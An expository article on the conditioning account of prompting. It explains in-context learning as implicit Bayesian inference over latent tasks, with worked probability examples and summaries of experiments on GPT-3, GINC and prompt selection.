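# How prompts steer language model outputs: the conditioning account, its predictions and its failures

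## What it means to condition a language model on a prompt

A language model predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, called the prompt, it returns a probability for each word that might come next. A different prompt can change these probabilities drastically. The same model will continue one prompt as a news report and another as computer code. The conditioning account explains this by treating the prompt as evidence. On this account, a model trained on many kinds of text infers the task, format or kind of writer from the prompt and continues accordingly. Much of this explanation can be stated exactly, which makes it possible to check.

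### Tokens, training and base models

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In their example of prediction, a model given "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. If it drew "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77.

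The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. After each prediction, they adjust the network's weights, the numbers that define it, to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model. Developers also choose how much to draw from each source of text. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) drew 60% of the training examples from filtered web pages, although those pages held more than four fifths of the tokens collected. Wikipedia, a small source, was repeated about 3.4 times. The probabilities a model assigns to different kinds of text therefore reflect the developers' weighting rather than the make-up of the web.

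Assistants such as ChatGPT go through post-training as well. Developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, on human preferences between two answers, and on problems whose answers a program can check. The volume is small by comparison. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the open Olmo 3 models, against 45 billion of post-training, which is under 1%. The effect on behaviour is large all the same. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce what an early GPT model did with this prompt:

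> Translate to French: The small dog

Given an instruction, the model continued with "The small dog crossed the road." This is not an absurd prediction of text, since plenty of sentences begin that way, but it is useless as a response to the instruction. The conditioning account is primarily a claim about base models, and whether it still describes post-trained models is a separate and harder question.

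### GPT-3 and the puzzle of few-shot prompts

The line about the small dog is a zero-shot prompt: it states a task and gives no worked example. A few-shot prompt contains several. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use this one:

> Albert Einstein was German
> Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
> Marie Curie was

Given this prompt, GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to name a nationality, and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means doing a task from information in the prompt alone.

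Interest in why it works dates from GPT-3. Brown and colleagues ran the model on more than two dozen datasets with no example, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy went from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. The gains were far larger on a task they had made up, in which the model had to recover a word from a string like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". There it scored 8% with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. (Reversing the letters of a word stayed below 1% however many examples it got.)

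Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples taught GPT-3 something new or only showed which of its existing abilities was wanted. They thought the answer might vary by task. They reasoned that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, while the model seemed to learn to unscramble words from the examples. Researchers now call these two possibilities task learning and task recognition, though Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* that they do not all define the distinction in the same way. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Prompt Report* that the word "learning" may mislead, because the examples may only specify a task.

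Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, took a side. Few-shot examples, they argued, mostly serve to locate a task that the model already knows, and they called this task location. If that is right, a well-chosen prompt without examples should do as well as one with ten. They tried it on French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation on which higher is better. One of their formats contained nothing but the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. Another announced that a "masterful French translator" was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. These are the scores for the larger of their two models, which they took to have about 13 billion parameters (trainable weights):

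| Prompt format | No example | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and a colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 32.9 | not run | not run |

The two new formats with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten. Adding one example to the colon format made the results worse, probably because GPT-3 continued the example as if it were the previous line of a story, judging from the outputs.

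This is good evidence about translation but about little else. Reynolds and McDonell tested only one task, and they could not rerun the condition in which Brown and colleagues had reported a score of 38.3, which used the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples. Task location was also almost certain to be the better explanation for translation, since nobody could learn French from ten sentences. The same reasoning does not apply to the scrambled words. Reynolds and McDonell proposed a sharper test but did not run it. In many zero-shot failures, the model wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores instead of a translation. If examples only locate the task, excluding these failures from the score should bring the results with 0 and 64 examples close together.

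### Bayes' rule on a small case

"Locating" a task is a metaphor, but probability theory has an exact counterpart. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B cases in which A also holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose 10% of a model's training texts are medical notes and 90% are novels. The prompt is an opening line, such as "Patient reports poor sleep since March", and a medical note is 20 times more likely than a novel to open with that line. Is the text more likely to be a medical note or a novel?

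The kind of text is what statisticians call a latent variable: it shaped the words but does not appear among them. Write z for it and x for the prompt. The prior P(z) is how probable each kind is before the prompt comes in, so 0.1 and 0.9. The likelihood P(x | z) is how probable the prompt is if a text of kind z produced it. The posterior P(z | x) is how probable each kind is once the prompt is known, and Bayes' rule gives it:

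P(z | x) = P(x | z) P(z) / P(x)

where P(x) is the sum of P(x | z) P(z) over all the kinds. If the line opens a novel with probability L, it opens a medical note with probability 20L. The posterior for a medical note is then (20L × 0.1) / (20L × 0.1 + L × 0.9), which is 2/2.9, or 20/29, about 69%. L cancels out. It makes no difference how rare the line is, only how much likelier one kind of text makes it than the other. And although the line points to a medical note by 20 to 1, nearly a third of the texts that open with it are novels, because there are so many more novels.

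The prediction for the next token y averages over the two kinds, each weighted by its posterior:

P(y | x) = P(y | x, note) × 20/29 + P(y | x, novel) × 9/29

This average is the posterior predictive. Say the next word is "Denies" (as in "Denies chest pain") 5% of the time in notes and 0.1% of the time in novels. The mixture gives "Denies" a probability of about 3.5%.

Each continuation will usually read as either a medical note or a novel, not a blend of the two. Once the program has drawn "Denies", that word is evidence too. It is 50 times more likely in a note than in a novel, so the odds of a note go from 20:9 to 1000:9 and the posterior passes 99%. Out of a hundred continuations, about 69 will be medical notes throughout and 31 will be novels. Reynolds and McDonell made the same point in terms of people. They described the output as a distribution over how anyone might continue the prompt,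 in which an ambiguous prompt gets continuations that do not fit together, as if different authors had written them.

When Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. They noted that its training data was weighted much less towards news than that of earlier models, which in Bayesian terms means a low prior on news articles. Putting three complete news articles before the sentence fixed the problem.

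### Why training should favour these proportions

Pretraining minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the model that gave "all" 0.44 loses 1.2 if "all" comes next, and 2.7 if the next word is "your". Now let p be the true distribution of the next token and q the model's. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with q when p is true:

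D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) [log p(y) − log q(y)]

The model's average log loss is the entropy of p plus this divergence, a decomposition that *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) writes out. Entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, which training cannot remove. The divergence is zero only when q equals p, and training tends to reduce it. If a predictor ignored the opening line and kept its odds at 10 to 90 instead of the correct 69 to 31, its log loss in guessing the kind of text would be 1.4 bits higher on average for texts with that opening.

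### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that prompts work by conditioning may mean any of three things:

(a) The model's output is a probability distribution given the prompt.

Given a prompt, a language model produces a probability distribution over possible continuations. This distribution approximates the conditional distribution of the training text, which is how likely each continuation would be in text of that kind that began with the prompt.

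(c) The model gets there by inferring a latent task.

Claim (a) is true of every language model, including one with random weights that outputs gibberish. No observation could count against it, and it explains nothing.

A mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in new text of the same make-up would count against (b). If 69 in 100 new texts with the clinical opening are notes and the model writes notes 95 times in 100, then (b) fails for that prompt. Base models do fairly well on such checks over short stretches of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that if scaling some group of probabilities up or down would lower the log loss, training has not reached a minimum. Base models are therefore often well calibrated, so events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning in post-training gives no such guarantee, and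 *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that it can break calibration.

As an approximation, (b) is decent for the next few words after a human-written prompt but poor for a long passage. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave base models of up to 72 billion parameters 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution, and let them write up to 1,024 tokens. On the human originals, log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly. In the models' own text, entropy per token kept rising, which should not happen if the two distributions match. Larger models were hardly better on prose. At the rate of improvement typical of their measurements, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The likely cause is that pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token of human text,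 whereas a model that generates must build on its own slightly odd output.

Other checks on (b) are less direct. The probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, and in theory this product is the same whether the text is processed forwards or backwards. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews work in which models favour the natural order in practice, so at least some models do not match the true distribution. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) found that GPT-2, already an old model, poorly reproduced the spread of human readers' guesses. I put less weight on that result because readers' guesses are not training text.

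Claim (c) could be false even where (b) holds. A giant table could list how often each continuation followed every opening in the training text. It would match the training text perfectly on those openings without inferring anything. It would have no entry for a new opening, and few-shot prompts are nearly always new because, as Xie and colleagues note, ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Their paper stated (c) formally.

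Two kinds of observation would be evidence against (c). The first is success on a task that appears nowhere in the training text, since the model would then have no known task to infer. GPT-3's unscrambling of words may be an example. The second is sensitivity to the order of the examples in a prompt. If the examples are independent instances of one task, their order gives no information about the task, so a model that inferred it by Bayes' rule would give the same answer in any order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, add a related check in which the model generates further examples before it answers. Averaged over many runs, its prediction should not change, because the generated examples contain no new information.

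Passing such tests would not reveal how the model works internally. Falck and colleagues invoke a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which implies that any predictor unaffected by the order of its data behaves as if it were inferring a latent variable, whatever its internal workings. Nor does (c) require a network to carry out Bayes' rule step by step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that pretraining builds the rule into the weights once and the model reuses it on each prompt without consulting an explicit prior. Evidence for this has to come from inside the network. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports such evidence from small models trained on a known set of tasks. Each task had its own internal vector, and the models mixed these vectors in proportions that closely followed the Bayesian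 posterior as the context grew. For models trained on ordinary text, researchers are still working out how much of a task the examples convey, and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) asks which components of a task a model recovers from them.

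## How training on mixed text produces a predictor that infers the task

During pretraining, a model receives only tokens, without labels for whether a text is a medical note or a novel, and the log loss depends only on tokens. But when the texts come from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the lowest possible log loss infers the source by Bayes' rule. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues derived this for any network trained on sequences from many sources. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues restated the argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) to explain how a prompt affects such a network.

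### From log loss to the Bayes predictor

Suppose each training text comes about in two steps. Chance picks a source z (a task, topic, format or writer) with probability P(z), and the source then produces a text t with probability P(t | z). A model that receives the text without the source faces a mixture, which Genewein and colleagues call ξ:

ξ(t) = Σ_z P(z) P(t | z)

Let q be the model's own distribution over texts. As with single tokens, its average log loss exceeds that of ξ by a KL divergence:

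E[−log q(t)] − E[−log ξ(t)] = D(ξ ‖ q)

A model at the minimum therefore gives every text its mixture probability.

A model that matches ξ on whole texts must also match it token by token, after every opening that can occur. Write x for the tokens so far and y for the next one. The probability of y is the probability of the longer passage divided by that of the shorter:

ξ(y | x) = Σ_z P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z) / Σ_z P(z) P(x | z)

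By Bayes' rule, P(z) P(x | z) divided by the sum underneath is the posterior P(z | x). That leaves

ξ(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

This is the posterior predictive, the same average that gave "Denies" its 3.5%. The posterior arises because the source is hidden and accurate probabilities lower the loss, even though the training procedure doesn't specify one.

How much does the predictor lose by not knowing the source? The mixture is a sum that includes the true source's own term, so ξ(t) is at least P(z₀) P(t | z₀), where z₀ is the true source. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

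−log ξ(t) ≤ −log P(t | z₀) + log(1/P(z₀))

For medical notes with a prior of 0.1, the extra loss is at most 3.3 bits over the whole text, however long it is. On a note of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.003 bits per token. For a source that produces one text in a million, the bound is 20 bits. A rarer task requires more evidence from the prompt, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the task's rarity.

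Ortega and colleagues tested this on a case with a known answer. They trained a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Each training sequence was ten flips of a single coin, and the coin's unknown bias differed between sequences. If every bias is equally likely, the Bayes predictor's probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 3/5 after two heads and a tail. Only the counts of heads and tails matter, so heads then tails leads to the same prediction as tails then heads. The trained network's internal states formed nearly the same grid as the pairs of counts, although nobody had programmed it to count.

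### What the derivation assumes

Both papers assume that the network has enough capacity to represent ξ and that training reaches the minimum. A real language model satisfies neither assumption exactly, but a very low loss shows that its predictions are close to those of ξ on average.

For prompting, the most important condition is that the prompt be the sort of text the training distribution produces. D(ξ ‖ q) weights each opening by how often it occurs. If an opening occurs once in a trillion texts, a bad prediction after it adds almost nothing to the loss, so training hardly corrects it. Ortega and colleagues note that on inputs absent from training, the output depends on how the network happens to generalise. The same is true of sequences longer than any in training.

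Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that limited capacity, limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs could keep the largest models from reaching the Bayesian ideal. They expect models to approach it as they improve. The derivation implies this for text that resembles the training text, but not for unusual prompts, because a model can lower its average loss without getting better at them.

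Few-shot prompts jump abruptly from one example to the next, which ordinary documents rarely do. Would a model that had learned ordinary documents perfectly still give the right answer after such a prompt?

### Documents from hidden Markov models

Xie and colleagues answered this for artificial documents that they generated with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves through a chain of hidden states, each of which depends only on the one before, and each state emits a visible token. In their illustration, the hidden states resemble the slots of a Wikipedia biography, where a name is followed by a nationality and then an occupation. A table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Xie and colleagues call this table a concept, written θ, and it is the latent task in their theory.

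A hidden Markov model generates each document from beginning to end using a single concept drawn from a prior p(θ). The concept therefore persists across sentences, and a language model has to infer it to predict well.

A prompt consists of n examples and a test input. Each example has k tokens, and the last is the answer, such as "German" in "Albert Einstein was German". All the examples follow the same concept, θ₀, but each starts over, and a delimiter such as a new line separates them. Every step within an example could appear in a biography, but the step from one example to the next could not. In a biography, an occupation follows the nationality, while in the prompt another name does.

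### How wrong concepts drop out

Write S for the examples, x for the test input and y for the answer. Bayes' rule gives the prediction as an average over concepts:

p(y | S, x) ∝ ∫ p(y | S, x, θ) · exp(n·r_n(θ)) · p(θ) dθ

r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [ p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ₀) ]

The factor exp(n·r_n(θ)) is the likelihood of the prompt under θ divided by its likelihood under θ₀, written to make the number of examples, n, explicit. It is always 1 for the right concept, θ₀. If θ is wrong, r_n(θ) is the average evidence per example in its favour, and if this settles at a negative number, the factor shrinks exponentially as n grows. At −0.5 per example, it is about 0.007 after ten examples and 0.00005 after twenty. The wrong concept's contribution to the average therefore approaches zero, even if its prior was much higher than the right concept's.

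But r_n(θ) need not be negative. The jumps between examples are improbable under every concept, and they may be less improbable under a wrong one. Xie and colleagues therefore require that the evidence inside each example outweigh whatever the jump can do. Their distinguishability condition is that for every θ other than θ₀,

Σ_{j=1…k} KL_j(θ₀ ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KL_j is the KL divergence between the right concept's and θ's predictions for the j-th token of an example, so the left side is the total evidence one example provides against θ. On the right, ε_delim limits the evidence the delimiter could add for θ, and ε_start allows for examples that begin at an unusual point in the chain.

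If the condition holds, then by Theorem 1, as n goes to infinity,

arg max_y p(y | S, x) → arg max_y p_prompt(y | x)

where p_prompt is the distribution that actually generated the prompt. In words, the most probable answer according to a model of ordinary documents becomes the most probable answer to the task. No predictor can have a lower error rate.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept is one of the pretraining concepts, and that no step has probability zero under that concept. The result covers only the top answer, so the probability the model gives to that answer could still be wrong. The result also describes a limit, so it does not establish how many examples are enough.

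### Why longer examples help

The left side of the condition is a sum over all k tokens of an example, while the error terms arise once per example. If each token provides 0.4 units of evidence against a rival concept and the error terms add up to 1.5, a three-token example provides too little evidence (1.2) and a five-token example provides enough (2.0).

The sum treats the input and the answer the same way, so inputs help identify the task even without their labels. For example, "Albert Einstein was" is more likely to start a biography than a recipe, whatever comes next.

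If a rival concept is so similar to the right one that the condition fails, its predictions are similar too, so confusing the two does limited harm. Under a further smoothness assumption, Xie and colleagues prove that the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

They also tried longer examples on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a dataset in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. All the test passages had 200 to 300 characters. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples of that length and 70.7% with five examples of 500 to 600 characters, even though these did not match the test passages in length. Repeating the five short examples did not help (69.6%), but ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The results fall in the predicted order, but they are weak evidence because they come from a single dataset and the best and worst differ by less than two points.

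### The GINC experiments

The theory describes a perfect model, so Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC to test whether trained networks behave similarly. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table turns the pair into a token such as "aw". The concept governs how one property follows another, while the entity tends to stay the same, as the subject does in a biography. They generated 1,000 documents, totalling about 10 million tokens, from five equally likely concepts.

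They then trained LSTMs and transformers on the documents. Transformers, the design behind GPT-3, have direct access to every earlier token. The prompts contained 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. For both, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

To check that the concepts were responsible, Xie and colleagues changed the data in three ways:

- They trained a transformer on documents from a single concept. There was then nothing to infer, and more examples brought no improvement.
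- They made the transitions random, so that every pair of tokens occurred but no concept held a document together. In-context learning failed.
- They kept the original training data but wrote the prompts with five new concepts. In-context learning failed again.

The failure on new concepts is expected of a Bayes predictor, because a concept with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which used GINC again, likewise reports that pretrained models could not learn in context when the data did not match the topic.

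Xie and colleagues also tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set. Such sensitivity to order is evidence against inference by Bayes' rule, although Theorem 1 does not rule this sensitivity out, because the theorem covers only the limit of many examples. Poor training may be part of the reason, since the network in this test was a four-layer transformer, which fitted its training data worse than the larger ones did.

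In some settings, a prompt with no examples gave higher accuracy than a prompt with a few, especially when the transitions in the training data were close to deterministic. Accuracy recovered as more examples were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt interferes with the model's predictions at first. This fits their theory, since a jump between examples is less probable when the training documents are more regular. Something similar may explain why Reynolds and McDonell's colon format did worse with one example than with none.

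The comparison between networks raises a different problem. These are the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with 64 examples of ten tokens each:

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

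Xie and colleagues point out that accuracy rose from 81% to 85% between two transformers with the same loss, which their theory does not explain. That rise alone needs little explanation, since the intervals overlap and the smaller network did slightly better with a vocabulary of 150. The LSTM is a clearer case, because it was 11 points more accurate than the 16-layer transformer despite a slightly higher loss. They suggest this is because an LSTM resembles a hidden Markov model in structure. Whatever the reason, average loss on documents is a poor measure of accuracy on prompts that hardly ever occur in documents, so two networks can be equally close to ξ overall but far apart on few-shot prompts.

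Small transformers can get very close to the ideal loss on the kind of sequence they were trained on. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) compared their loss at each position with the theoretical value for data from hidden Markov models, and found that the measured losses converged to the theoretical values as training went on.

### What later proofs relaxed

Real text does not come from hidden Markov models, and real prompts contain only a handful of examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, relaxed the assumption about text. In their model, each answer can depend in almost any way on the input, noise and hidden variables governed by a concept. Hidden Markov models are a special case. They prove that a perfectly pretrained model predicts by Bayesian model averaging, meaning that it weights each concept's prediction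 by that concept's posterior probability. The proof does not depend on the type of network, which they say partly explains why LSTMs succeeded on GINC.

They also bound the extra log loss from not knowing the concept. With |Z| equally likely concepts, the average over t examples is at most log|Z|/t, which is the earlier bound with a prior of 1/|Z|. For five concepts, the total is at most 2.3 bits.

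Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replace the infinite limit with a finite number of examples. They prove that, with high probability, the error comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, and that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the margin shrinks. Their proof allows for a model that has learned the pretraining distribution imperfectly. It also holds when the labels in the examples are flipped at random, because a wrong label can lower the likelihood of the right task by only a limited amount, and the inputs make up for it. They conclude that in this setting, examples identify a task rather than teach one. They leave open what happens with tasks absent from pretraining.

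One of the assumptions they describe as mild is demanding. It requires every token to have a probability above some constant in every context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that constant has to be below 1/50,000. Their key lemma then requires the KL divergence between the right task and each rival to exceed eight times the logarithm of 50,000, or about 125 bits. A one-line film review with a one-word label is unlikely to provide that much evidence against a similar task.

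Zhang and colleagues object to a different assumption, that the trained model is close to the true distribution after every possible sequence of tokens. They call this unrealistic, and the weighting in D(ξ ‖ q) supports them, because training does almost nothing to correct the model's predictions on sequences that almost never occur. Their analysis bounds the pretraining error by the sum of two terms, one that falls exponentially with the transformer's depth and one that falls more slowly with the number of training tokens.

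Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate what a model gets wrong from what nobody could know. They study tasks in which the model predicts a number, with squared error as the loss, and split the error exactly:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the Bayes predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the Bayes predictor, because a few examples do not fully determine the task. When the pretraining data mix several types of task, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples, leaving only the difficulty of the particular task.

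A proven upper bound on the gap depends on the number of training prompts N, the number of examples p in each prompt, and the number of features m that the network learns. Apart from an approximation error, the bound is proportional to m/(pN) + 1/N. Adding examples to each training prompt shrinks only the first term. To shrink the second, a developer needs more prompts, and so more tasks. If the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, the gap grows by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

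However, their transformer is designed to average over the examples, so order doesn't affect its output. That is reasonable for examples drawn independently, but it means their result cannot explain the order effects in GINC.

### Which features of the training data matter

All these proofs start from data in which something hidden stays constant across a passage. In real text, that could be a template that several phrases follow. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage with similar templates, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later in the same article, "Infant mortality in 2013". They found such pairs by training a model for one step on the earlier phrase and measuring how much its prediction of the later one improved.

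They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued to train GPT-2 models on the damaged text. Accuracy on few-shot tasks fell by 51% relative to models that had continued on clean text. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered accuracy by only 2%. The paired phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, so the clean text had been training the models to continue patterns over long distances. The 51% probably overstates how much such pairs matter in ordinary pretraining, because random endings also train the model to expect patterns to break off where they should continue.

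Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied the data more systematically, using images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets instead of text. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then another to be labelled. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or find the matching character in the sequence. To test for the second ability, they gave arbitrary labels to characters held out of training.

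Transformers learned to use the sequence only when the data met two conditions. Characters had to come in bursts, so that the one to be labelled had often just appeared, and there had to be many different characters, each of them rare. Words in natural text follow a similar pattern, in that a rare name tends to occur several times in one article and then not for a long while. Transformers learned to use the sequence more when each character had several possible labels but kept the same one within a sequence.

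In most of these experiments, models that used the sequence well were bad at memorising labels. Models did both well when character frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent near 1, so the tenth most common character appeared about a tenth as often as the most common. Word frequencies in natural languages have roughly this exponent, although Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

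Chan and colleagues' results are compatible with GINC, although they seem to contradict it. Their transformers succeeded on characters they had never met, which Chan and colleagues count against the idea that models merely draw on what they saw in training. But the new characters still followed a rule the models had used throughout training, when they got bursty sequences right by finding the matching character and copying its label. The GINC prompts with new concepts changed the rule itself.

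The results also conflict on LSTMs, which did best on GINC but never rose above chance here. Different memory demands probably explain this. In GINC, a network mainly has to track which of five concepts applies, while here it has to keep eight images and their labels available for comparison, which is much easier with direct access to earlier items.

### Choosing examples by the task they imply

Mao and colleagues object that research on the Bayesian account of task recognition relies on synthetic data or pure theory. An experiment in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a partial exception. If a model infers a task from examples, the best examples should be those that most raise the posterior probability of the right task. Wang and colleagues turned this prediction into a procedure for choosing examples.

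They represented each latent task with ten new tokens, which they added to the vocabulary of GPT2-large, a model with under a billion parameters. They froze the model and adjusted only the new tokens' input vectors until the model did the task well with these tokens in the prompt. Such a sequence of tuned vectors is called a soft prompt. They then measured how probable the model made the task's tokens after each of 100 labelled candidate examples, and kept the four examples with the highest scores.

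Across eight classification datasets and eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, these four examples gave a relative 12.5% improvement in accuracy over randomly chosen examples. The advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the tuned tokens with random ordinary ones, so the gain came from what the tuned tokens had captured about the task. The order of the selected examples made little difference on most datasets.

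They also tried GSM8K, a set of math word problems that was hard for models of the time. The largest Llama 2 scored 54.3% with examples selected by a small Llama 2 model and 50.2% with random examples. ChatGPT scored 81.2% with the selected examples and 76.5% with random ones. Choosing the examples most similar to each question worked almost as well for the large Llama 2, at 53.5%. The test had only 200 questions, so that 0.8-point difference amounts to fewer than two questions.

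The procedure works as the theory suggests, but there may be other reasons for its success. In a dataset of film reviews, the selected examples tended to be longer and more complex than the rest, and across tasks the labels were usually balanced. Such examples might help even a model that was not inferring a task. It is harder to explain the transfer between models this way. Examples selected using GPT2-large also improved the results of models from other developers, and among models of similar size the gain was largest for a version of GPT-3, whose training data included much of GPT-2's. If the usefulness of an example depends on a posterior, and the posterior depends on the training text, then models with similar training text should benefit from the same examples.

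## Which prompts steer best, and what no prompt can reach

If prompts are evidence, the best prompt is the one that points most strongly to the task, as Wang and colleagues assumed when they chose examples. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) found that the best prompt is often not a typical sample of the task, even though that seems the obvious choice. They worked mainly with sequences of coin flips, which are simple enough that one can try every possible prompt.

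### The best evidence for a coin

In the paper's first case, each training sequence comes from one of two equally common coins. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The aim is to find a prompt of, say, ten flips that makes the predictor continue as if it had the 70% coin. Seven heads and three tails would be a typical run of that coin.

A head is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely from the 70% coin as from the 20% coin, so each head multiplies the odds for the 70% coin by 3.5. Each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Starting from even odds, the two prompts lead to:

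seven heads and three tails: 3.5⁷ × 0.375³ ≈ 340 to 1

ten heads: 3.5¹⁰ ≈ 276,000 to 1

Ten heads in a row are unusual even for the 70% coin, which produces them about once in 35 attempts. But the 20% coin produces them about once in ten million attempts, and the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A typical run of the 70% coin would need 21 or 22 flips to provide as much evidence.

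The best prompt depends on the training data as well as the task. If the two training coins had landed heads 70% and 95% of the time, a tail would be six times as likely from the 70% coin, and the best prompt for the same task would be ten tails. If every bias is equally common in training, the predicted probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), as it was for Ortega and colleagues' coins. The best prompt of up to ten flips for predicting the next ten then resembles the task again, with seven heads and three tails. (For predicting only the next flip, six heads and two tails are better, because (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) is exactly 0.7.) With training data skewed towards coins that mostly land tails, the best prompt becomes eight heads and two tails.

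The best prompt is sometimes hardly better than the rest. In the two-coin case, the predictor gives the next head a probability of 70.0% after ten heads and 69.9% after the typical run. The difference is larger with five flips, at 69.9% after five heads and 62.9% after three heads and two tails. Since many prompts come close to the optimum, a search that scores prompts on a limited sample often picks the wrong one. Wenliang and colleagues found this even when they searched for prompts for the exact Bayes predictor. The precise form of a prompt found by automatic search may therefore mean little.

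### Skilled players and film reviews

People often prompt a model with demonstrations by an expert, hoping it will continue at the same level. To test this, Wenliang and colleagues used a game with two slot-machine arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. The training data came from players whose skill ranged from choosing at random to Thompson sampling, an expert strategy that uses the results so far to draw a plausible payout rate for each arm, then picks the arm with the higher rate. Each training sequence contained eight moves by one player, followed by 300 moves by an equally skilled player on two new arms. The first eight moves therefore gave information about the second player's skill but not about the new arms.

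Wenliang and colleagues tried all 65,536 possible prompts made up of eight moves and their results. In the best ones, the player tries one arm, wins nothing, switches to the other arm and wins every time, though the last result makes no difference. These prompts led to higher rewards than the expert's demonstrations, which had to be about four times as long to work equally well. Even a handwritten prompt with no exploration worked better than expert demonstrations of the same length.

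The explanation is that an expert's moves are not always distinctive. When both arms are about equally rewarding, an expert switches between them and looks much like a random player. Skill is easy to recognise when one arm always gives a reward. Given the results in the best prompt, a random player would choose the winning arm seven times in a row in 1 game out of 128, and the expert in 5 out of 12. So how well a demonstration conveys skill depends on how an unskilled player would have acted in the same situation.

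The same group also fine-tuned GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on film reviews, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write positive and negative prompts of one to about twenty words. They then looked for the prompts that gave the lowest log loss on real reviews of each kind. The best ones averaged about three words. For positive reviews on Gemma 3, they included "A+." and "An easy 10 out of 10." Longer prompts may do worse because they convey more than an opinion. For example, a prompt that praises the animation suggests a positive review but also an animated film, and most films aren't animated.

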